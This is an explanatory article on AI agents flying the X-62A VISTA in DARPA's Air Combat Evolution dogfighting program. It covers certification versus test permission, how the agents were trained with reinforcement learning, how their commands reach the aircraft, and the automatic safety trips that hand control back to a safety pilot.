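# AI-piloted flights of the X-62A VISTA in DARPA's Air Combat Evolution program

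## The aircraft, the program and the difference between test permission and certification

In September 2023 a software agent, a trained program that chooses an aircraft's manoeuvres, flew a modified F-16 fighter in practice air combat against an ordinary F-16 flown by a human pilot. A pilot also sat in the cockpit of the modified jet, the X-62A VISTA, watching and ready to take over. The flights took place over Edwards Air Force Base in California, using agents that had mostly learned to fight by trial and error in simulation. They were part of Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a program of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, gives the closest approach as 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles per hour, but doesn't specify whether that speed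 was one jet's or the rate at which the two closed.

No one had certified the AI agent that flew the X-62A, and no one could have at the time. *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air*, published by The War Zone, quotes a video about ACE in which Colonel James Valpiani said that neither civil nor military authorities had a pathway for certifying machine learning agents in flight-critical systems. Valpiani was then commandant of the US Air Force Test Pilot School, which operates the X-62A. The agent could still fly a fighter close to another crewed aircraft, largely because engineers had converted the X-62A three decades earlier to test flight controls that might behave badly. The Air Force also only had to permit a test, which requires much less than finding the agent safe for service.

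### Dogfights, fly-by-wire and in-flight simulators

A dogfight is close-range air combat in which the pilots can see each other and each tries to get behind the other and into a position to shoot. *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (2024) treats it as a problem in three-dimensional geometry, limited by what the aircraft and the people in them can physically withstand. Pilots have to balance speed and height, and a pilot who arrives too fast overshoots and ends up in front. With better sensors and missiles, most air combat now happens beyond visual range, and DARPA expected dogfights to be rare in future. Air forces still teach them because they are a hard test of basic flying and of a pilot's reliability. They are also dangerous to practise. Valpiani cited dozens of midair collisions among F-16s and F/A-18s over the last few decades, according to Air & Space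 Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*.

The F-16 is a fly-by-wire aircraft. The pilot's stick sends a signal to computers, which work out what the aircraft should do and move the control surfaces accordingly, as Edwards AFB's *Test Pilot School students validate smart aircraft control system* explains. Because the commands pass through a computer, engineers can change what the stick does or let something other than a stick supply them.

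In-flight simulators exploit this. Their computers hold a mathematical model of another aircraft. When the pilot moves the stick, the computers calculate how the modelled aircraft would respond and make the real one respond the same way. VISTA (Variable In-flight Simulator Test Aircraft, with small variations between sources) has imitated the Joint Strike Fighter, India's Light Combat Aircraft and NASA's X-38, according to *VISTA In-Flight Simulator* (2005), a brochure from Calspan, the flight research company that supports the aircraft. The person flying the simulation sits in front and need not be qualified on the F-16. A safety pilot sits in the rear cockpit, which has the controls a pilot in command needs, and an automatic monitor backs that pilot up.

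Calspan wrote in the brochure that engineers can change the simulation system quickly, without extensive verification and validation (the formal checking that software meets its requirements and does its job), because the system is "not safety-of-flight critical". This mattered a good deal seventeen years later, when an agent flew the aircraft.

### From NF-16D to X-62A

The only VISTA began as a two-seat F-16D. Its builders added heavier landing gear, a second control stick in the centre of the cockpit, and a larger spine behind the canopy to hold the extra computers. Vintage Aviation News' *Flight Test Files* dates its first flight in this form to 9 April 1992 and reports that a lack of money grounded it soon afterwards. It returned in 1993 for 95 flights with a steerable engine nozzle. The Test Pilot School then used it for teaching, but sources differ on when this began. *Outgoing director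 of research at TPS shapes legacy via X-62A VISTA* (Hatch, 2023) gives 1992, while Air & Space Forces Magazine's *X-62 Variable-Stability In-Flight Test Aircraft* gives a delivery date of January 1995, which fits better with the grounding and the nozzle tests.

By 2021 almost a thousand students and staff had used VISTA to practise testing aircraft with dangerously poor flying qualities, or to try out new technology at reduced risk. William Gray, the school's chief test pilot, gave this figure in *NF-16D VISTA becomes X-62A, paves way for Skyborg autonomous flight tests* (Casem, 2021). On 14 June 2021 the Air Force changed the aircraft's designation from NF-16D to X-62A. The N meant that it was a permanent test aircraft, too heavily altered to convert back, while the X is for aircraft meant to test radical configurations.

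The new name came with an upgrade, complete by 2022, that let outside software fly the jet. Lockheed Martin (2023) describes its three parts. The VISTA Simulation System (VSS), from Calspan, lets experimental control software fly the aircraft inside a restricted envelope, a set range of speeds, angles, loads and other conditions. A Model Following Algorithm makes the X-62A behave like another aircraft. The System for Autonomous Control of the Simulation (SACS), from Lockheed Martin, passes flight data to an agent and turns the agent's commands into lower-level ones. Que Harris, Lockheed Martin's lead flight controls engineer for the aircraft, explained in the ACE video that agents send their commands as if to a simulated model of VISTA, and called the arrangement a "sandbox for autonomy". The agent took roughly the role that the visiting pilot in the front seat had always had.

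According to Casem, the Air Force ordered SACS to support Skyborg, an Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) program for cheap uncrewed aircraft that fly alongside crewed ones. It did not order SACS for dogfighting.

### What ACE was for, and who took part

DARPA announced ACE in May 2019. According to DARPA's *Training AI to Win a Dogfight* (2019), the program was more about trust than dogfighting. The agency wanted pilots to become something like mission commanders, directing several uncrewed aircraft from their own cockpit, which they could do only if they could leave the flying to the machines. The agents would earn trust through dogfighting, as new fighter pilots do. A dogfight also has a clear objective and a measurable outcome, which makes it convenient for training software. DARPA planned to move from simulation to small-scale aircraft and then to full-sized ones. With the upgraded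 X-62A available, the program skipped the middle stage and saved a year or more, according to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023).

DARPA's program page, *ACE*, lists four challenges: improving the performance of individual aircraft and small teams, building trust in that performance, extending both to larger mixed forces, and building the infrastructure for full-scale experiments. The list does not include certification, which is different from trust, because ACE set out to measure trust as an attitude of human pilots. In one strand of the work, test pilots flew in L-29 jet trainers at the University of Iowa while cockpit sensors recorded their physiological responses, so that researchers could look for signs of whether a pilot busy with other tasks was really leaving the flying to the software. Pilots can trust an unsafe system, so even if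 ACE had met all its goals, it would not have settled whether the software could be certified.

DARPA managed the program. The Test Pilot School supplied the aircraft and the test pilots, Calspan supported the X-62A under contract, and Lockheed Martin's Skunk Works handled autonomy integration. Four organisations flew their own agents in the first flights: the companies EpiSci, PhysicsAI and Shield AI, and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, a university research centre. Kohler's April 2024 list of partners omits PhysicsAI and adds the company Cubic and MIT Lincoln Laboratory.

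AFRL was a partner in ACE, but it also tested a separate program, Autonomous Air Combat Operations (AACO), on the same aircraft during the same weeks of December 2022. According to AFRL, AACO's agents fought a simulated adversary beyond visual range, while ACE's agents dogfought simulated opponents. Engineers could switch the X-62A from one program's software to the other's in minutes. Statements about "the AI flights" of that month may therefore refer to either program or both.

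The main dates are these:

- **May 2019:** DARPA announces ACE.
- **August 2020:** Agents compete in simulation in the AlphaDogfight Trials, a preliminary to the main program.
- **June 2021:** The NF-16D becomes the X-62A.
- **December 2022:** Agents fly the X-62A for the first time.
- **September 2023:** The X-62A, under an agent's control, meets a human-piloted F-16.
- **May 2024:** Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, rides in the front seat during an agent-flown test.

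The work has since moved to other aircraft. In July 2026, DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent was flying an F-16 from the standard fleet, fitted with a kit that lets the pilot flip a switch between human and AI control. The pilot remains on board to monitor the agent.

### Four terms

Reinforcement learning trains software by reward. The program tries actions, usually in a simulator, receives a score for the results, and gradually shifts towards actions that score well. Developers choose how to score the results instead of specifying the right move for each situation, and the program learns whatever behaviour the scoring favours.

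This training produces a policy, a rule that takes the agent's observations and returns an action. A simple policy is a function π with *a* = π(*o*), where *o* is the observations at some instant (such as the aircraft's speed and attitude and the opponent's position) and *a* is the action. In a neural network, a large set of numbers determines that function, and training adjusts all of them.

Run-time assurance means monitoring a controller while it operates and overriding it when it is about to break a safety limit. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, point out that the method works for human pilots as well as for flight controllers whose safety is hard to verify. Some versions switch completely to a backup manoeuvre, while others blend it in gradually as the aircraft approaches the limit.

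An aircraft is airworthy in a particular configuration if it can take off, fly and land safely within approved limits. If the configuration or the limits change, its airworthiness must be reassessed. For example, a jet may be airworthy only with a safety pilot aboard.

### Two different judgements

Permission to test covers a particular flight or series of flights. Whoever grants it must decide whether the aircraft poses an acceptable risk under the limits and safeguards set for those flights. In the US Air Force, a Military Flight Release allows an aircraft in a stated configuration to fly within stated limits. Certification is a formal finding, against stated criteria, that a design is safe for its intended use, and only safeguards that will remain in service count towards it.

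For example, in 2016, before ACE, students at the Test Pilot School flew VISTA with L1, an experimental control law designed by a professor and two graduate students at the University of Illinois. A control law is the rule flight computers use to turn commands and sensor readings into movements of the control surfaces. L1 was adaptive, and Ball's *VISTA gives TPS clearer view of new flight control system* describes it as a backup for any fly-by-wire aircraft, able to learn quickly how the aircraft is flying and help it after a control surface or system fails.

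For the test, VISTA's simulation computers imitated the failures while the aircraft itself stayed sound. If anything went wrong, the VSS would lock out the research controller and return control to the safety pilot, according to University of Illinois' *Upcoming F-16 testing featured in Aviation Week*. A reviewer could therefore accept the flight without believing that L1 worked, as long as they believed that the lockout worked and that the safety pilot would have enough altitude and time to recover.

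An authority would need to know much more to certify L1. In service, the damage would be real, and there might be no second pilot in the rear cockpit and no healthy flight control system to fall back on, since L1 is meant for cases where that system has failed. Good behaviour in the test is only partial evidence of how L1 would perform in those conditions, because the test covered only failures that the testers had thought of and chosen. Norris, in *Adaptive Safety System Flies On Variable Stability F-16*, called the flights a critical step toward "eventual certification", which is about right, since the flights did not themselves certify anything.

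Learned agents pose a further difficulty because engineers normally build the case for aircraft software by writing requirements and tracing each one to the code that fulfils it. *Formal and Practical Elements* (2023), a paper on certifying machine learning for vision-based landing, explains why this method breaks down. Training sets the numbers inside the model automatically, and they do not usually correspond to any physical requirement, so engineers cannot trace a requirement to a particular line of code. The paper proposes statistical guarantees instead. Costello (2023), summarising a summit on autonomous behaviour in military aircraft, was still urging the certification community to develop methods.

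Kohler writes that machine learning had been "historically prohibited" in flight because of high risk and a lack of independent control. The X-62A addresses the lack of independent control by carrying safety pilots who can disengage the agent by means the agent does not control, but the agent is still as hard to inspect as it was before.

Kohler calls the software that the ACE team kept changing "flight-critical", whereas Calspan's earlier brochure described the simulation system as not critical to safety of flight. The brochure predates the upgrade, so it does not show how engineers classified the new software. But the two descriptions could both be true. An agent steering a fighter towards another fighter is critical to what happens in the next few seconds, but its failure need not mean the loss of the aircraft if something independent of the agent intervenes soon enough.

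An AACO official said of the December 2022 flights that the X-62A's safety trips, which automatically disconnect the experimental software at set limits, let the team update an agent and fly it again within hours without running into airworthiness or safety issues. That seems too little time to examine a retrained network to the standard that certification demands. The approval to fly probably rested mainly on the limits and the people around the agent, which stayed the same when the agent changed. This is an inference from the pace of the updates, and the official was speaking for AACO rather than ACE.

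## How the dogfighting agents were trained and connected to the aircraft

Engineers could update an agent within hours, but the Air Force test pilot Gregory Search writes in *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that training for ACE could take years. Most of the training happened in simulation. One detailed public description covers an agent that a Lockheed Martin team built for the AlphaDogfight Trials, the simulated competition that preceded the main program. That team was not among the four whose agents flew in December 2022, so the description is a guide to the method rather than to the exact software on the X-62A.

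### The AlphaDogfight Trials

Eight teams took part in the trials, which ended in August 2020. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) built the simulator and a set of opponents. Some entries followed hand-written rules, while others relied on machine learning throughout. The agents fought APL's opponents on the first day of the final event and each other on the second. The top four then competed in a knockout tournament with 20 fights per round, starting from positions that favoured neither side.

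Heron Systems' agent won DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials and beat an Air Force F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulation. Lockheed Martin's agent, PHANG-MAN, came second. It also beat a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 Weapons Instructor Course 5–0, according to Pope, Ide and colleagues (2023), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*.

These scores are weak evidence about real flying. The human fought in a virtual-reality cockpit, with an icon pointing towards the opponent whenever it was out of view. The agent received the exact position, speed and attitude of both aircraft. It won many of its points by taking head-on shots and exploiting the pilot's mistakes.

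### How the second-place agent learned

PHANG-MAN trained on an F-16 model in JSBSim, an open-source flight simulator. It received a set of observations fifty times per simulated second and each time returned four numbers, for aileron, elevator, rudder and throttle. The first three were inputs to the F-16's flight control system, much like the movements of a pilot's stick and pedals, and did not directly set the positions of the control surfaces they were named after.

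The agent's observations covered its own altitude, attitude, speed, turning rates, accelerations, control-surface positions and fuel. They also included the opponent's altitude, attitude and velocity, and the distance and direction to the opponent. For many of these values, the observations also included the change over the previous ten steps, or a fifth of a second.

An aircraft's gun did damage whenever the opponent was between 500 and 3,000 feet away and inside a cone 2 degrees wide ahead of the aircraft's nose. At a distance of *d* feet, the damage per second was (3,000 − *d*)/2,500, so the gun did 40% as much damage at 2,000 feet as at 500 feet. An aircraft lost when its health ran out or when it dropped below 1,000 feet. If neither had happened after 300 seconds, the fight was a draw.

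An untrained agent hardly ever gets its opponent into that cone, so a reward for damage alone would leave it with almost nothing to learn from. Pope and colleagues used reward shaping, which means adding rewards for behaviour that tends to lead to success. For a policy that learned to get behind the opponent and stay there, the main terms at each step were roughly these:

| Situation | Reward |
|---|---|
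| Directly behind the opponent and pointing at it | +1 |
| Directly in front of the opponent | −1 |
| Opponent within 1 degree of the agent's nose, 1,000 to 2,900 feet away | up to +3 |
| Agent within about 2 degrees of the opponent's nose, 400 to 4,100 feet away | down to −3 |
| Behind the opponent but closer than about 800 feet | down to −2 |
| Below about 1,300 feet | down to −4 |

Another term rewarded closing in from behind, but less so at short range, to discourage overshooting.

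The altitude penalty started above the 1,000-foot floor to leave a margin. It was 2 points at 1,300 feet and almost the full 4 at 1,200. A penalty can make an agent less likely to fly too low but can't prevent it, so guaranteeing that the agent stays above the floor requires a limit outside the agent. One early version of PHANG-MAN trained with this penalty still lost 7 of 300 evaluation fights by going below 1,000 feet. The version that entered the final lost none that way.

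PHANG-MAN consisted of four separately trained policies. Three could each fight a whole dogfight. One sought the position behind the opponent, as in the table. The "aggressive shooter" attacked from any direction and was rewarded most for close shots. The "conservative shooter" was rewarded equally for shots across its firing range and did more to evade distant fire. The fourth policy, a selector, chose ten times a second which of the other three would fly. Each of the three took up to a month to train, and the selector took up to a week. Against every opponent in the evaluation, the selector won at least as often as the best single policy.

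Later rewards also counted for more in the selector's training. Both levels discounted future rewards by 1% per step, but the selector's steps were five times as long. For the three flying policies, a reward two seconds away counted for about 37% of an immediate one. For the selector, a reward ten seconds away counted for the same share.

All four policies learned through an algorithm called soft actor-critic, which trains two kinds of neural network together. The critic estimates how much reward will follow from an action in a given situation. The actor is the policy itself, and training shifts it towards the actions that the critic rates highly. Over a whole fight, the actor tries to maximise the expected sum of

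*r* + α*H*

at each step, where *r* is the reward and *H* is the entropy of the policy, a measure of how widely it spreads its choices. The number α sets how much that spread is worth. Without the second term, an agent tends to settle on the first manoeuvre that works and stop looking for better ones.

Pope and colleagues first trained the agent against easy scripted opponents. Once it won more often than it lost, they added harder ones, including its own earlier versions (self-play) and imitations of rival teams' agents. The agent faced thirty opponents besides self-play. After a hundred fights against each, the training system chose opponents based on recent results, so that the agent spent most of its time fighting those it still had trouble beating.

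In the final, Heron's agent pressed in head-on and fired at close range, while PHANG-MAN tended to break off inside 800 feet and look for a better position. PHANG-MAN hit more often, but from further away, so each hit did less damage. Its developers suspected that a training shortcut had caused this weakness. They had given both aircraft ten times the normal health to get more shooting practice out of each fight, and had not let the agent see how much health its opponent had left.

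Their published formulas suggest another cause. At 800 feet, the reward for hitting the opponent had dropped to about 2% of its full value, while the penalty for taking hits was still near its maximum. Training on those terms encourages an agent to break off, even though the competition gave the most damage for close shots. Nobody had written a rule telling it to do so. The behaviour probably came from the mismatch between the training rewards and the competition's scoring, which is hard to notice until a strong opponent exploits it.

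### From the trials to ACE

The ACE teams trained their agents on a larger scale. Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World*, an account by one of the company's engineers, describes agents fighting millions of simulated dogfights a day. The agents fought in a league, where the best ones met increasingly capable opponents. Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, DARPA's manager for ACE, put the total number of simulations in the "billions", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. APL also made its scenarios harder by adding fights of two aircraft against one.

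Before letting an agent fly, Shield AI required it to win more than 90% of the fights it started with an advantage and lose fewer than 10% of those it started at a disadvantage. The company also measured how smoothly the agent used the controls, how it managed g-forces and how accurately it aimed. Agents that passed in simulation went through ground tests with real aircraft hardware before flying the X-62A.

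Hefron said that the early training simulations had not included rules against overloading the airframe, and that the teams added them before live flight.

The teams did not all use the same kind of network. A group from the Air Force's AI partnership with MIT joined ACE in 2022 and within six months flew a liquid time-constant network, which has an internal memory and a speed of response that depends on its input. According to Search, however, the program fixed the observations, actions, task and training method in advance, which left teams little room to explore.

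### From an agent's command to a control surface

The same fixed interface made it practical to run several teams' agents on one aircraft. APL wrote the ACE Distributed Operations Manager (ADOM), the software that connected the agents to the aircraft. Mike Avera, APL's technical lead for ACE, said the agents could not fly the X-62A without ADOM. APL also developed the simulated weapons, implemented the training rules that keep practice combat safe, and set up links that let the pilots and the ground team follow what was happening.

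Search writes that ACE agents controlled the stick, rudder and throttle. Papers on two other projects describe the commands differently. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* covers X-62A flights in September 2024, in which Singletary and colleagues tested a safety filter with a human pilot. Their software commanded a roll rate and a load factor (lift divided by weight, which the crew feel as g). In *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024), a neural network flew a simulated X-62A by commanding the same two quantities and the throttle lever position.

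The descriptions are compatible because a pilot of a fly-by-wire aircraft moves the stick to request a certain roll rate or amount of pull, and an agent can send the same request as a stick position or directly as a number. But neither of the other projects involved an ACE agent, and ACE's interface may have differed in detail.

The 2024 flights are still useful for following a command through the aircraft. Suppose that an agent in level flight at 250 metres per second (about 490 knots) asks for 4 g. The command goes to SACS, the Lockheed Martin module that links such software to the aircraft and runs on a mission computer nicknamed the "Einstein Box", according to Mönch's *First Engagement of AI on a Tactical Aircraft*. SACS converts the load factor into a pitch rate, the speed at which the nose should rise. In the simplified flight model that Singletary and colleagues used, the relation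 with the wings level is

pitch rate = (*g*/*V*)(*n* − cos θ),

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, *V* the airspeed, *n* the load factor and θ the angle of the nose above the horizon. For this example it gives about 6.7 degrees per second. At 150 metres per second the same 4 g would need about 11 degrees per second. The real conversion inside SACS may be more elaborate. A roll-rate command needs no conversion and passes straight down. Lower layers of software then work out how far to move the elevator, ailerons and rudder.

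Those lower layers include the Model Following Algorithm, which makes the X-62A respond like another aircraft, and the VISTA Simulation System (VSS). Their place after SACS is inferred from their functions. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory, they imitated an F-16 in December 2022. The X-62A is a modified F-16 but is heavier than a standard one, so the imitation would presumably be closer to what an agent trained on a standard F-16 had learned to fly.

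Calspan's *X-62A Completes First Successful VSS Flight* explains that the VSS works alongside the original flight control computer. The Air Current reports that the VSS disconnects the experimental software when the aircraft nears any of more than 200 limits.

An agent with only stick, rudder and throttle commands cannot directly move a control surface, change any of those limits or stop the safety pilot from taking over. It also doesn't have to keep the aircraft stable. The F-16's designers made it unstable for agility, so it doesn't return to steady flight by itself after a disturbance, and conventional software makes constant corrections. Search notes that an agent would be unlikely to succeed if it controlled the surfaces directly. On the X-62A, older, better understood software did this work, but the learned agent chose where to go and how hard to turn, so it could still point the aircraft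 at another one.

Each agent sat at the top of this stack, so engineers could replace it without rebuilding the layers below. This is probably why exchanging agents took only minutes. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that in the build-up to the dogfights, the two pilots on board switched between agents in flight to compare them. Engineers loaded new versions from laptops beside the aircraft, and sometimes loaded them after takeoff.

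### How the agent knew where its opponent was

For the simulated dogfights of December 2022, DARPA varied the starting positions, adversaries and capabilities of the simulated weapons. From September 2023, the opponent could be a real, crewed F-16, but the weapons were still simulated.

The X-62A had no sensors that could follow a nearby fighter in every direction. A radar in the nose covers only a cone ahead of the aircraft, and in a dogfight the opponent spends much of its time outside that cone. Hefron told reporters that the ACE team had planned from the start to use a data link instead (The War Zone, *Next Big Challenge for AI Dogfighting Is Keeping Track of Enemies Up Close*). Both jets carried pods, and the F-16's pod sent that jet's position and motion to the X-62A, which passed them to the agent as part of its observations. According to Cubic (2024), which made the pods, the system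 can also insert computer-generated aircraft into an exercise.

So the opponent was sending the agent its own position. An enemy would not do this, and the agent would face a much harder problem if it had to rely on real sensors. According to Search, fewer than 100 numbers may be enough to describe an adversary's state, whereas sensors may produce megabits of data every second that other software must first turn into a position. The War Zone's *X-62A Toting Infrared Search and Track Pod* reports that an agent used live infrared data in Have Heat, a later test on the X-62A.

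Hefron disputed that ACE had simply fed the agent perfect data, because the linked data contained noise that simulator data would not. That is a fair but limited objection, since the September 2023 flights tested whether an agent could manoeuvre against a human when it had a good, slightly noisy picture of the fight, but not whether it could form that picture itself.

### The gap between simulation and flight

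Noise in the data is one cause of the sim-to-real gap, the difference between how an agent performs in simulation and how it performs on the real aircraft. A simulator leaves some things out and gets others slightly wrong. After millions of practice runs, an agent may depend on those errors.

For the X-62A safety-filter flights of 2024, Singletary and colleagues modelled the aircraft's load factor as approaching the commanded value smoothly, without exceeding it. In that model, capping the command at 4 g keeps the aircraft at or below 4 g. When the pilot pulled hard on the stick in flight, the software capped the command, but the measured load factor exceeded the limit by a fraction of a g. The researchers attributed this to the delay between a command and the aircraft's response. The overshoot was harmless, but an agent that had learned in simulation to fly right up to a limit could cross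 it in the air for the same reason.

ACE officials described the gap between their simulations and flights in general terms. After the first flights, Hefron reported no major issues but "some differences" from the simulated results, without saying how large they were. Valpiani, the Test Pilot School's commandant, later spoke of "many deviations" from the simulations, even when the aircraft received what he called perfect data about its opponent. The remarks are compatible, since many small deviations need not amount to a major issue, but they give little idea of how well the simulations predicted flight.

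Shield AI reports that pilots on early flights found its agent closed too aggressively when moving in for a gunshot. They suggested a rule of thumb that tied closing speed to distance from the opponent, and engineers built it into the agent's training. The company says precision and safety improved immediately at later tests, but it gives no figures. If the agent had met Shield AI's thresholds before it flew, then winning nine in ten simulated fights did not ensure that an agent would fly in a way experienced pilots found easy to work with.

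Shield AI made such changes from one flight to the next. Varying the simulator during training can also narrow the gap, because the agent cannot then rely on one version of the physics. Lockheed Martin's AlphaDogfight team listed this technique, called domain randomisation, as future work. In 2025, Lockheed Martin and Test Pilot School students used it in Have Remy, a separate X-62A project in which agents dodged simulated missiles. Participants told Aerospace America that the agents handled the move from simulation to flight.

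### What "non-deterministic" means here

In the Air Force's announcement of the dogfights, Kohler calls the software "non-deterministic artificial intelligence". A deterministic program always gives the same output for the same input and starting state. The phrase could therefore mean that the agents acted partly at random, or that they changed while flying. It could also loosely mean that they were hard to predict.

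As *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* explains, soft actor-critic learns a stochastic policy, which gives a probability for each possible action instead of a single choice. During training, drawing actions at random from those probabilities helps the agent explore. After training, developers can have it take the most likely or average action every time. A network with fixed weights then produces the same command whenever it receives the same observations. A network with memory, such as the MIT group's, can be just as repeatable if it also receives the same history.

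PHANG-MAN seems to have chosen its actions deterministically in competition. Its developers noticed that identical copies of the network, given identical inputs, produced slightly different outputs on different graphics processors. The differences were around one part in a million, and the team suspected that the processors rounded numbers differently. They would hardly have noticed differences that small if the agent had chosen its actions at random.

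The tiny rounding differences turned some wins into losses. The agent acted 50 times a second, and each slightly different command led to a slightly different position, which led to a different next command. Pope and colleagues removed most of the differences by cutting the observations to six decimal places and the commands to two. This cannot remove all of them, because two nearly equal numbers can still be cut to different values.

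On the X-62A, wind, fuel load and data-link noise would all have varied by much more than a millionth. Two fights from the same planned start would therefore have gone differently even if the agent always gave the same output for the same inputs. An observer could easily mistake the effect of these varying inputs for non-determinism in the agent.

Little suggests that the agents learned in flight. The quick updates that the Air Force Research Laboratory reported took place between flights, as did Shield AI's. Loading a new agent after takeoff replaces one trained network with another, which does not require learning in the air. The U.S. Air Force's *SECAF Kendall experiences VISTA of future flight test at Edwards AFB* describes the aircraft as having a tool for developing and testing flying capabilities "in real-time using machine learning". This phrase is more ambiguous, but given the other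 accounts, it probably refers to the quick exchange and testing of agents.

That leaves sensitivity to small changes, which is well documented for the AlphaDogfight agent and likely for the agents that flew. The public accounts do not settle whether any of the agents that flew also chose actions at random. "Non-deterministic" may also have meant only "not rule-based". Pope and colleagues describe the autopilots and terrain-avoidance systems already in service as "deterministic and rule-based", but a system can be deterministic without being rule-based. An engineer can rerun a fixed network on recorded inputs and get the same commands every time. This helps in investigating an incident, but it does not explain why the network gave those commands or provide assurance about untested inputs.

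On one Have Remy flight, the agent tried to turn left by banking right and pushing, according to First Lieutenant James Wang, a flight test engineer in the front seat. A pilot would normally bank left and pull. The maneuver lifted the crew out of their seats under negative g, and the aircraft then went into a dive. The agent might well have done the same thing again given the same inputs, but the crew had not expected it.

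## Safety trips: the automatic limits that disconnect the agent

The safety trips of the VISTA Simulation System (VSS) depend only on the state of the aircraft, not on predictions of what an agent will do. They therefore work the same way whether a student pilot, a badly designed control law or a neural network caused the problem. This is why a system from the 1990s could help protect a crew from a kind of software its designers had never tested.

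### What happens in a trip

According to The Air Current, the VSS disengages the experimental software as the aircraft approaches a limit, then stabilises the aircraft and transfers control to the safety pilot. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) gives examples of the quantities that such a system may monitor. The list covers both the X-62A and a Calspan Learjet with similar equipment, so it may not match the X-62A's limits exactly. The right-hand column gives the usual aeronautical reasons for monitoring each quantity.

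| Quantity | What a limit on it guards against |
|---|---|
| Angle of attack, between the wing and the oncoming air | A stall or loss of control |
| Sideslip, the angle at which the air meets the aircraft from one side | Loss of control, or heavy sideways loads on the tail |
| Load factor, both vertical and sideways | Overloading the airframe or the crew |
| Airspeed | Flying too slowly to manoeuvre, or fast enough to damage the structure |
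| Roll angle and roll rate | Violent or disorienting rotation |
| Deflection of the elevator, ailerons and rudder, and how fast they move | Extreme or rapidly alternating commands |

Limits on the control surfaces help even though agents on the X-62A did not command the surfaces directly. The experimental software between the agent and the surfaces could have its own faults. A surface also moves before the aircraft has fully responded, so a limit on its movement can give earlier warning than a limit on the aircraft's motion.

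A trip turns off the experimental controller or the simulated aircraft dynamics, and the jet goes back to flying like an ordinary F-16. Because the VSS envelope is smaller than the F-16's own, a pilot should still be able to recover an aircraft that has just crossed a VSS limit.

When a trip disconnects the agent, the aircraft keeps its speed, bank and direction of flight, so it isn't immediately comfortable to fly. Bill Gray, the Test Pilot School's chief test pilot and a safety pilot for ACE, told The Air Current that things "still look like they're going bad initially, but then they slowly get better". The aircraft can stabilise without returning to level flight, so if a trip occurs in a dive, the safety pilot may still have to pull out.

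### Old trips, new software

The software that the safety trips could disconnect changed frequently. According to The Aviationist's *AI Agents in Action* (2024), the ACE team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across 21 test flights, in three test windows starting in December 2022. In one four-week window, the team changed more than 30,000 lines and refined up to 8 million neural-network parameters per agent.

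Each retrained agent was to some extent a new one, so good behaviour by last week's version was only indirect evidence about this week's. Gray said of the trips that the team "left those alone", so earlier evidence about them still applied. He called this hugely important because the team was handing the aircraft to "completely unproven robots". If the trips had changed along with the agents, the safeguard would have been unproven too.

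*A Limited Evaluation of Predicting Pilot Opinion of Aircraft Handling Qualities* (Kivioja, Larson and colleagues, 1996) describes the first project to use VISTA after its development. In September 1995, test pilots landed VISTA while it imitated ten other aircraft, some with poor handling. They began each approach 300 feet to one side of the runway centreline, then manoeuvred across to land when they were 300 feet above the ground. VISTA already had over 100 automatic trips, which guarded against excessive loads, failed sensors or computers, and vibrations that could damage the structure. If the system tripped during an approach, the safety pilot took over at once.

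Calspan's 2005 brochure describes a "quad-redundant" VISTA Integrity Monitor that backed up the safety pilot. The monitor had four parallel channels, so a fault in one need not remove the protection. This separate, more dependable monitor helps explain why Calspan did not class the simulation system itself as critical to safety of flight.

However, the number of limits has grown from over 100 to over 200 since 1995. Weingarten (2004), in *Flight and Aerospace Research*, reports that engineers replaced the VSS's outdated computers between 1999 and 2004 and built a ground station to test its flight software before loading it onto the aircraft. In 2021, Casem wrote that the upgrade then under way would "fully replace" the VSS, but The Air Current reports that the core system of trips stayed the same.

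Both accounts can be true if the team moved the existing limits and trip logic onto new equipment, or if the monitor was separate from the parts the team replaced. In the first case, three decades of use would support the limits and logic but not the reliability of the new hardware, which would have needed its own tests. That experience also came mostly from human pilots and conventional control laws. An agent might approach a limit faster or from a more unusual attitude than they did, and the trips would then protect the crew only if the limits left enough room to recover.

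### How much margin a limit needs

A trip takes time to act, and the aircraft takes more time to respond, so engineers must set the limit short of the condition they want to avoid. The two examples below use illustrative settings, not the X-62A's real ones.

**Load factor.** Suppose that an agent commands 9 g, and that the load factor *N* follows the command *u* with a simple lag:

d*N*/d*t* = (*u* − *N*)/*T*.

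Singletary and colleagues used a lag of this form in their model of the X-62A. If *T* is 0.5 seconds, then at 7 g the load factor is rising at (9 − 7)/0.5 = 4 g per second. The rise slows slightly as the load factor increases, so if the disconnection takes 0.1 seconds to have any effect, the aircraft gains another 0.36 g. To keep the aircraft below 7.4 g, the trip must be set at about 7 g.

The margin depends on what the agent commanded. If it had commanded only 7.5 g, the load factor would have been rising at 1 g per second and the overshoot would have been about 0.1 g. If engineers can't predict the agent's commands, they must either assume the largest one it could send or cap the command before it reaches the aircraft.

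The same equation helps explain Gray's description of a trip. If the command drops to 1 g as soon as the disconnection takes effect, the load factor is still above 3 g half a second later.

A large margin has a drawback too, because it causes trips during maneuvers that would have been harmless. Each unnecessary trip inconveniences the crew and loses the researchers a test point. Before the 1995 landing tests, Kivioja and colleagues had to drop six of the 18 planned aircraft configurations, either because the system tripped off in flight or because VISTA imitated them badly.

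**Altitude.** Suppose that an aircraft is diving at an angle γ at a constant speed *V*, and pulls out with its wings level at a load factor *n*. In the flight model that Singletary and colleagues used, and with no lag in the load factor, the height lost is

(*V*²/*g*) ln[(*n* − cos γ)/(*n* − 1)],

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. At 800 feet per second and 4 g, a pull-up from a 30-degree dive uses about 870 feet. (Treating the path as an arc of a circle gives about 890.) Every second of delay before the pull-up costs another 400 feet.

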